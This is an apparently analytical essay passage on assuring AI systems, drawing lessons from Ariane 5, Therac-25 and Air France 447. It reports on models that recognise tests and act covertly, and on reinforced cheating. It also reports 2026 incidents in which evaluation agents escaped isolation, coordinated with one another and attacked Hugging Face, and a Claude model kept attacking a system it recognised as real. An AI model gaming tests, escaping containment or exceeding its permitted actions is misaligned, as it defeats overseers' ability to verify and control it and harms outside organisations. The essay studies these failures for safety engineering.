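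The limits on quantifying software reliability are not absolute. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their main conclusion but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt was whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that judged the results was correct. Ariane 5 shows why realism matters, because more simulated flights with substitute guidance units would never have found the fault in the real ones.

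Testing is also more informative when engineers already have good reasons to trust the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, n hours of testing without a failure justify expecting about 10n more. A manufacturer could therefore test for 10,000 hours, put a few units into service for a combined 100,000 hours, and use that experience to justify the next step. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the initial confidence being well founded, and AECL based its confidence in the Therac-25 on an analysis that had excluded programming errors.

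Another option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more protection must get it from a separate system. Two truly independent systems that each met this limit would fail together only once in 100 million demands, and engineers could realistically test each one. On the Therac-25, this would have meant keeping the hardware interlocks.

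### The Boeing 737 MAX as a test of learning

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service two decades after flight 501, so it is a fair test of whether the industry had learnt to distrust evidence from a different setting. Boeing had added MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company argued to regulators that the system's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year, though only after a second fatal crash. Boeing's argument repeated the mistake of relying on Ariane 4's record, and the pilots' lack of information recalls flight 447. A major manufacturer could still make a well-known mistake, and regulators did not stop it in time, though one aircraft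 is not enough to conclude that the whole industry had failed to learn.

### What three famous cases cannot show

Teachers choose these accidents because they are dramatic, well documented and easy to explain, which makes them a poor sample of how automated systems fail. Even a random sample of three would prove little. Suppose that all three accidents share some feature, such as a safeguard that depended on the thing that failed. The formula for clean records works here too, with "lacks the feature" in place of "fails":

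1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Even if 63 per cent of all such accidents lacked the feature, three chosen at random would all have it 5 per cent of the time.

Nobody has counted the similar designs that never failed, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. Ariane 5's engineers reused software without testing it in its new setting. That practice would look reckless if one in ten programmes that followed it had failed, but many managers would accept the risk if the figure were one in 10,000. The evidence from flight 501 would be the same at either rate, so we can't use it to estimate how risky the practice is.

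Each accident can be compared with a similar case that ended well: the Therac-20, the Ariane 4 flights, and the other A330 flights whose crews lost their airspeed readings. These comparisons are more useful than the similarities between the three accidents because much of the situation is the same within each pair, which helps to show what made the difference in that case. They don't show how often the same difference would matter elsewhere.

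Hindsight also distorts judgments about these accidents. Furniss quotes Jean-Marie Luton, then head of ESA, as saying after the inquiry, "Somebody should have found the error." Anyone who knows the outcome can go straight to BH, but the reviewers had to find it among thousands of other potential problems. The same bias affects the claim that a remedy "would have prevented" an accident, because the person making it already knows which fault to target. Hindsight also makes remedies look cheap, but Furniss reported that the changes after flight 501 could cost up to 320 million dollars, not much less than Le Lann's estimate of the cost of the failure.

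One way to reduce the bias is to look for remedies that people proposed before they knew the cause or the outcome. Examples are the Hamilton consultant's position check, the original plan to simulate Ariane 5's flights with the real guidance units, and Airbus's conference advice of December 2008. These are the best evidence that engineers could have acted in time, but they all come from projects that ended in an accident. Nobody knows how many other projects turned down similar proposals and had no accident.

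## Specifications and tests for trained AI models

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its limits. Engineers can write such a statement for a guidance unit because they decided what each part of its software should do. The large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude learned most of what they do in training, without anyone deciding what each part should do.

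### Behaviour that nobody wrote

A model of this kind is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a network may have billions of them. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers hope that a model that works on its training examples will also work on similar ones, but no strong method can guarantee this.

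Engineers could find the line in Ariane 5's guidance software that converted BH, the number that overflowed, but a developer can inspect every weight in a trained model without finding what makes it delete one file and keep another. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to particular concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that this was still some way from the understanding needed for assurance.

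They divide the verification of ordinary software into three checks:

- The specification has to satisfy the requirements.
- The program has to satisfy the specification.
- Any part of the program that doesn't come from a requirement has to be harmless.

The last check would have caught Ariane 5's alignment function, which no requirement of the new rocket called for. A general-purpose model consists almost entirely of functions that its buyer did not ask for. A company that buys one to summarise letters, for example, also gets its ability to write software and make legal arguments.

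OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are published documents that describe how the companies want their models to act. They resemble a code of conduct for employees more than a specification for a guidance unit, because they state aims rather than limits. A tester can compare a model's answers with such a document and count the departures, but the document does not state when the model will depart from it, or how often.

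Developers do have to state the goal of training exactly, and they can get it wrong like any other requirement. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that helped decide which American patients should receive extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. The model met its specification, as Ariane 5's guidance unit did, but in both cases the specification was wrong.

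### What a declaration of limitation would contain

Suppose a firm wants to use an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, to tidy its shared folders. The table compares what a useful declaration might contain for Ariane 5's guidance unit and for this agent. The details for the agent are invented.

| | Guidance unit | File agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions tested | Ariane 4's trajectory | 5,000 tasks, in English, on folders of up to 2,000 files |
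| Known limit | Shuts down if BH exceeds 32,767 | Deleted a file that somebody needed in 4 of the 5,000 tasks |
| What it needs from its surroundings | A rocket that gains horizontal speed slowly while the alignment function runs | A file system that keeps deleted files for 30 days; no internet access |
| What it does when it cannot continue | Reports an error and stops | Often tries other methods; does not reliably ask for help |
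| What would make the declaration out of date | A new trajectory | A new version of the model, new tools or new instructions |

The limit of 32,767 follows from the number format, so it holds on every flight. But the 4 failures in 5,000 were counted on one set of tasks, and another set might produce 40 or none.

Engineers also can't assume that a model will work in conditions that lie between those they have tested. A guidance unit that works at 100 and at 200 metres per second will very probably work at 150, but engineers can't reason this way about image classifiers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how researchers have altered pictures so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives a completely different answer. Developers can therefore state the conditions in which a model has worked, but they can't guarantee that it will work throughout the range those conditions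 cover.

Specifications can be much more precise about what an AI agent needs from its surroundings than about the model itself, because people design the file system and the network and can inspect them. A false statement about those surroundings can do as much damage as a fault in the model, as two companies found in 2026.

A one-page declaration would help only if someone with the authority to stop a release compared it with the intended use. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become a ritual, and that a large amount of irrelevant paperwork may be worse than none. On Ariane 5, the reasons for leaving BH unprotected were documented, but outside reviewers did not find them.

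### The case that AI is not exceptional

Kroll and colleagues think the lack of specifications is partly the industry's own fault. They argue that many developers have abandoned the usual requirements analysis because they assume machine learning is an entirely new kind of software. Surprising behaviour is common in all kinds of complex systems, and in their view it does not show that older safety methods have stopped working.

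Their main complaint is that benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score and compare models, measure a component, even when they are called safety benchmarks. Harm depends on the whole system, including the data, the filters, the users, the deadlines and the people who can delay a release. Good scores are therefore necessary but do not establish that the system is safe. They say that putting nearly every function into one large model does not change this, since the model then combines a vast number of parts and human choices in one component.

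They cite earlier work by Roel Dobbe and Inioluwa Deborah Raji for the view that safety is as much a social and organisational matter in AI as in older complex systems. They also cite Dobbe's criticism that many AI safety methods confuse safety with better functioning, and so shift responsibility on to front-line developers and users.

Kroll and colleagues cite site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, to show that changeable software can be dependable. Its main tool is an error budget, an amount of failure that managers agree in advance to accept. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it is down for longer, the engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Kroll and colleagues think this works largely because managers commit before they are under pressure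 to launch.

The example supports Kroll and colleagues' point about organisations better than their point about AI. Website outages are easy to notice, so engineers can measure how long they last. A model's rare harmful action may look like ordinary work, and for some harms the acceptable number is zero. Kroll and colleagues recognise that tolerances differ, noting that reliability engineers accept "the right amount" of failure while safety engineers try to avoid defined losses altogether.

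### Tests that a model can recognise

The tests before the three accidents were too few or left something out, but being tested did not make the equipment behave better. When investigators tested Ariane 5's guidance software with the correct trajectory, it failed on the ground as it had in flight.

Some researchers doubt that testers can rely on this with advanced models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recognises when it is being tested, behaves well during the test and pursues other goals once detection is less likely. The people in charge would believe their tests had verified its behaviour. Barrett and colleagues think that a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use may fundamentally change the risk.

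In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of a training method intended to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. In the tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and in one experimental training run the rate of such remarks rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. When the researchers altered the reasoning to make a model more aware of the test, it acted covertly less often, and when they made it less aware, it did so more often. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

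A small change to the formula for clean records shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model always behaves well in the tests it recognises, and that it recognises a share a of them. Then n tests without a failure are worth only (1 − a)n, and the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate becomes

3 / ((1 − a)n)

If a model passes 10,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03 per cent. The bound rises to only about 0.04 per cent if the model recognises 20.6 per cent of the tests, but to 3 per cent, a hundred times the first figure, if it recognises 99 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the results provide no useful bound.

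So 20.6 per cent would not be alarming in itself, but nobody knows the value of a. The 20.6 per cent figure comes from a single run and counts only what the model wrote. A model might recognise a test without saying so, or mention that it might be in a test and act no differently.

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible, but a trained model could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

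Models that recognise tests are a new problem for engineers who test components, but anyone who manages people has faced a similar one, because people also behave better during inspections. Barrett and colleagues note that system safety methods already deal with organisations whose members may deceive. Inspectors arrive unannounced and check ordinary work. Developers can similarly make tests more like real use and monitor models after release.

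If models can recognise tests, benchmark scores are even weaker evidence than Kroll and colleagues claim, which is another reason to examine the whole system. The remaining disagreement is about where to direct research. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risks from hypothetical future AI because it distracts from existing systems. But OpenAI and Apollo found that existing models could recognise tests, and a company that ignored this would misinterpret its own test results.

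### STPA on an agent that changes files

Analysts use STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards, to work out how each command in a system could be unsafe. They do not need to understand the inside of a component, so the method suits a part that nobody can fully specify. An example is the file agent, which can copy, edit and delete files. An employee gives it instructions, reads its summary afterwards and can stop it.

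The analysis starts with the losses that the firm wants to avoid, in this case work that nobody can recover. The hazard is that the agent can change or delete a file that has no good copy elsewhere. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must not be able to change or delete a file unless a good copy exists elsewhere.

The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back. The employee controls the agent, which controls the file system. The file system sends the agent a list of names and dates, and the agent sends the employee a summary. The drawing already shows a weakness, because the employee learns what happened to the files only from the agent.

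Next, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Command | Missing | Given when it shouldn't be | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies a file to the backup | It edits a file that has no copy | It copies a damaged file over the last good copy | It makes the copy after the edit | It stops copying halfway |
| Agent deletes a file | No hazard here | It deletes a file that somebody needs | It deletes the original before the copy is complete | It carries on into folders outside its task |
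| Employee stops the agent | The employee notices nothing | The agent is halfway through replacing a file, so neither version is complete | The files have already gone | The employee restarts it before anyone has found the cause |

Finally, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. The agent might delete a file that the accountants need every spring, because nobody had opened it for eleven months and the list the agent received included dates but not who relied on the file. The employee might stop the agent too late because the summary included "40 duplicates removed" but not that three of them differed from the originals. In both cases, no part of the system has broken. The employee might also press the stop button in time, but the button stops only the agent and not a script that the agent has already started.

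These explanations lead to requirements that an engineer can test. For example, the file system should keep the old version of every file for 30 days, and the agent should have no permission to alter those versions. These requirements protect the firm regardless of why the model chose the wrong file. They give the system around the model a specification in the Ariane sense, though the model itself still has none.

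Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a larger case, a company that uses an AI model of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. He identified several ways confidential code could leak. Security staff might lack the authority to shut the model down when managers wanted the research finished. The model might persuade a human reviewer that suspicious work was harmless. A safety command might fail unnoticed because there was no check that it had worked.

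Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. When he wrote, leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. His comparison is not a strict test, because he compared his results with an existing sketch of a safety case that was never meant to be complete. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things, and the company in his example was hypothetical.

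The best evidence he gives of practical value comes from Google, where two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgment was made in hindsight, but the work took little enough time that the method is worth trying.

Barrett and colleagues used STPA more generally, to list the ways people could lose control of a system that contains an AI model. Many of their entries concern a controller who misunderstands the model. The controller may underestimate what the model can do and so rely on safeguards meant for a weaker one, overestimate it and give it work it cannot do, or fail to notice that conditions have changed since its training. Other entries concern a controller who understands the danger but acts too slowly, or who will not switch the model off because the business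 depends on it.

The study covered only the operation of one simple arrangement, in which people control a system that contains AI. It left out systems with several interacting AI agents, and its worked example was invented. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they did not compare STPA with other methods. They add that no effective control structure may be possible for an AI far more capable than its controllers. An analysis that showed this in advance would at least give designers a reason not to build the system.

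STPA lists things that could go wrong but does not estimate how often they will, which also limits both studies. A firm still has to decide which of these problems to spend money on.

### Simpler components around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby would place as little trust in the model as possible. Engineers can make a system dependable by avoiding faults, tolerating them or recovering from failures. Avoiding faults requires a thorough understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for trained models at present. They regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative. They therefore rely mainly on tolerating faults, by surrounding the model with guards. These simpler components check the model's actions while the system is running and step in when an action is unsafe.

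Industry has long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality in much the same way. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked on this principle too.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example, a drone is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An AI model can fly it while an ordinary navigation system checks its position and an ordinary guidance system takes over if it strays. Engineers can assure both systems by conventional means, so the argument for safety hardly depends on the model. The file permissions and protected old versions would serve the same purpose for the file agent.

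This works only when a simple component can recognise danger. A permission system can check which folder a file is in, but it cannot determine whether the agent was right to change a clause in a contract. Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. A simple guard can brake for an obstacle straight ahead, but it misses other dangers and may brake abruptly. A more sophisticated guard needs AI to interpret the scene, and then the guard itself needs assurance. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona even though its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path.

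A second AI model could check the first, but this helps much less if both make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it isn't feasible to show that two such systems fail independently, and that some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Two models trained on similar data might well share blind spots, as Ariane 5's two guidance units shared a design fault.

Guards can also give early warning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest monitoring minor safety claims as well as critical ones. A self-driving car should never hit a pedestrian, for instance, but engineers can also count how often it comes within a metre of one. The firm with the file agent could count how often the permission system blocks an attempt to leave the permitted folder. If the count rose, the firm would learn, while the files were still safe, that its assumptions about the agent were wrong.

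Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is the most practical one available because it replaces a question about the model that nobody can answer with questions about ordinary software that engineers know how to answer. Engineers still have to answer those questions, because relying on a guard that nobody has assured adds another hidden assumption.

### Test environments that were not sealed

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that the barriers around some of their cybersecurity tests had failed. In these tests, a model tries to break into computer systems set up for the purpose. Both companies ran the models without some of the safeguards used in the public versions, in order to measure what the models were capable of. Safety therefore depended heavily on isolation, and the companies assumed that a model could not reach anybody else's computers, whatever it attempted.

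The assumption had been false at OpenAI for about eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents, although they are supposed to work separately |
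| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; around this time an internal team notices forbidden messages and internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then repairs the affected service and resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents are communicating and reaching the internet again |
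| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents with the attack |

In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the test environment had given the models no direct internet access. The environment was designed that way, but the agents found an indirect way out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents then coordinated the attack over several days. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation where two of the three work, put the number of agents in communication at roughly 1,200.

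That number matters because a barrier that would hold against one agent may not hold against many. Suppose that each attempt has a chance of 1 in 100,000 of finding a way through, and that each agent makes 100 attempts. A single agent then gets out about once in 1,000 evaluations. With 1,200 agents there are 120,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^120,000 ≈ 0.70

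If the agents can communicate, all of them can then use the same way out. The figures are invented, and real attempts are not independent. But isolating the agents from each other was as important as isolating them from the internet, and OpenAI had assumed that both kinds of isolation were in place.

The evaluation also encouraged the agents to look elsewhere for answers. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and some did go looking elsewhere. OpenAI reviewed the training that had contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating, which nobody had specified, had become more frequent during one run and that training had reinforced it.

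OpenAI's response in early July resembled AECL's early repairs to the Therac-25. Staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted the evaluations without understanding the wider problem, and within days the agents had found other routes. The leaders of that response did not know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May. The year before, Mylius had listed a delayed shutdown among his unsafe actions. In his scenario, commercial pressure caused the delay, whereas OpenAI says its staff did not understand what the signs meant. A rule set in advance that any unexpected internet access stops the test could address both causes.

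OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs the company examined. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data.

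These models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did not have to escape to get online, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. Ariane 5's partners had made a similar mistake when they agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. In both cases, each organisation relied on a description of the system's surroundings that nobody had checked against the real ones.

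The incidents also reverse the usual worry about tests. Researchers fear that a model will recognise a test and behave too well, but here the models took real companies for part of a test and attacked them. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued anyway, in two of them after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.
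- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to the belief that everything was simulated.
- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That fairly describes most of each run. A controller with a false picture of its surroundings can do harm while following its instructions, as Leveson's theory predicts. Opus 4.7 is a harder case because it recognised that the system was real. Anthropic says the model kept going because it assumed this was part of the challenge, so its picture of the task was still wrong. But Anthropic wants a model to stop once it recognises a real target, and Opus 4.7 did not. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that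 three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and spot checks can easily miss events that rare. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. The rate does not measure how dangerous the models are, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs really had an open connection.

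The Ariane 5 engineers left the real guidance units out of their simulations, so the tests were harmless but could not reveal the fault. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, tested real models without some of the usual safeguards, so they learned more about the models but made the tests dangerous. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. It also says that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. That check would not have required any knowledge of how the models work.

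## People as the last safeguard for AI systems

Simple guards such as file permissions cannot judge everything an AI agent does, so companies often rely on a human reviewer as the last safeguard. The Air France crash suggests three reasons why that safeguard might fail:

- People who mostly monitor a machine lose the skill to do its work themselves.
- They accept what the machine proposes, even when it is wrong.
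- They cannot take over quickly without a clear picture of the machine's state.

Researchers can test all three claims, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on them.

### Skill: the colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Because the same doctors work both with and without this help, researchers can check whether they get worse at working alone.

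*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

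AI may not have caused all of this. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. If they had merely become dependent on AI, their results with it should have been better than their earlier results without it, because randomised trials have found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. But they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, less than they had found without it before, though that difference could be chance.

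Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, especially for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI, which would be a problem of attention more than of skill.

Other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The study could have missed a modest loss, since its confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent.

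Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Even a temporary effect would be a problem for a safeguard, since people who supervise AI work with it every day. But a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), casts doubt on this explanation, because detection without AI did not decline at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination units for three years. However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss.

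*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish colonoscopy study. The evidence that using AI erodes a skill is therefore weak so far, at least for people who keep practising it. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies still did every examination themselves. A programmer who stops writing code and only approves what the AI writes is closer to the operator in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, and the colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about that case.

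### Accepting wrong answers

The evidence that people accept a machine's mistakes is stronger. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme form "cognitive surrender". They gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

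Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly programmed it to give either the right answer or a wrong one that sounded confident. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that participants who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate than the baseline when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

On these figures, using the chatbot pays off on average if it is right in a share r of cases such that

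25r > 15(1 − r), so r > 0.375

An assistant that is right four times out of ten would therefore improve the average result, so relying on it makes sense for someone who only wants a good average. But a safeguard has to work when the machine is wrong.

A third experiment, with 450 participants, measured how well people do in those cases. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, they rejected only 20 per cent of the wrong advice. When they earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right, they rejected 42 per cent. That is a large improvement, but they still missed 58 per cent of the errors, which makes them a very weak safeguard. By comparison, the British nuclear guidelines mentioned earlier let engineers claim that safety software fails on as few as one demand in 10,000.

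In another experiment, researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong, so that nobody could explain reliance on it as sensible delegation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people answered 27 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and 9 per cent with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the score with AI to 16 per cent.

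Some of these participants would have answered correctly on their own but were wrong after consulting the model. This is a common-cause failure of the kind that destroyed Ariane 5. A human check is valuable mainly because a person might make different mistakes from the machine, and much of that value disappears if the person starts from the machine's answer. Supervisors could write down their own answer first, but they would then lose much of the time the machine saves.

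The participants were solving puzzles for small rewards, and professionals may be more careful in their own field. A randomised trial in ordinary medical practice, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely tell the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake, because careful and trusting doctors would have reached much the same conclusions if the chatbot was mostly right.

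### More work than people can read

Even a careful reviewer can check only a limited amount of work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is added to the product.

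| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

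The percentages understate the change. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent of a much larger total, so the number of such pull requests grew roughly ninefold:

3.1 × 32 / 11 ≈ 9

But people kept reviewing. Measured the same way, the number of items that received a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds. Most of the reviewers' extra work went into approvals without comment.

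This did the company no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had added little, at least to routine changes. But He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals are a crude measure, because they miss unnoticed defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use of it.

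*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few very active people caused it. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Those developers were already unusual, since colleagues had reviewed only about half of their changes in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

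Neither study shows how often people approve AI's work unread, because a reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully, and a fleet operator may read code that no colleague has reviewed. But in interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that the volume could lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some of the developers used AI to understand changes and decide which needed most attention. The software company StrongDM has gone further and instructs its agents that people must not review the code at all, which at least makes it clear that human review is not a safeguard there.

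### Taking over without a clear picture

The A330's computers detected that their airspeed readings disagreed and immediately handed control to the pilots. A system built on machine learning may not detect when a person needs to take over. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car designed to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and good weather. The car can use a camera to check for fog, but if the software that interprets the image is itself a trained model, it will sometimes miss the fog and fail to alert the driver.

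A trained network may also mistake something entirely new for something familiar, because it tends to learn only the features it needs for its training task. More varied training data helps, but cannot guarantee that the network will recognise everything new. An organisation that plans for a person to take over "when the system is unsure" is relying on a warning that may not come, just as flight 447's stall warning went silent when the stall grew worse.

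An alarm that does sound may not be enough either. OpenAI's on-call staff received one during the cybersecurity tests in June 2026, but let the evaluation continue because they did not understand the signs.

Most research on taking over from automation concerns drivers and pilots, who have seconds or minutes to respond. For people who supervise AI agents, the problem is instead how much they have to reconstruct. Suppose the file agent from the previous section stops after 2,000 actions and prompts an employee for instructions. At ten seconds per action, the employee would need more than five and a half hours to work out what happened. The employee could read the agent's summary instead, but it may leave out the mistake that caused the problem.

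### How supervising AI differs from flying

A pilot is responsible for one aircraft, but a person who supervises agents may be responsible for thousands of actions a day. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions a day, 1 per cent of which are harmful, and the supervisor checks every action and catches 42 per cent of the harmful ones, as the participants with a bonus and feedback did. About six harmful actions would still go through each day. If the supervisor had time to check only half of the actions, about eight would go through.

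Unlike pilots, people who supervise AI also need no licence or simulator training. The crew of flight 447 had practised losing their airspeed readings, though not in the conditions they faced. An employee may never have seen an AI agent make a serious mistake before having to deal with one.

Mistakes by language models are also harder to notice than many instrument failures. An airspeed of 60 knots at 35,000 feet is obviously impossible, but a language model can present a false claim in the same fluent prose as a true one. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiment sounded confident when it was wrong. Fluency may well make people more trusting, but comparing right answers with wrong ones does not show how much.

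Supervising AI is easier than flying in two other respects. The supervisor can often stop the system to think, whereas a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in the air. A draft contract, for example, can wait until tomorrow. Many actions are also reversible. A deleted file can be restored if the system keeps old versions, though a payment or an email to a customer usually can't be undone.

Organisations can use this difference to reduce the reviewer's load. The file agent could work freely wherever protected copies exist and ask for approval only before doing something irreversible. The employee would then see perhaps ten requests a day instead of a thousand and could give each one proper attention.

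### When human checks work

People do catch machines' mistakes. Crews kept control of the aircraft in all 13 cases of false airspeed that the BEA studied. At Tyler, Fritz Hager and the operator found the Therac-25 fault that AECL's engineers had missed. They had an evening to experiment, knew which failure they had to explain, and were strongly motivated to explain it.

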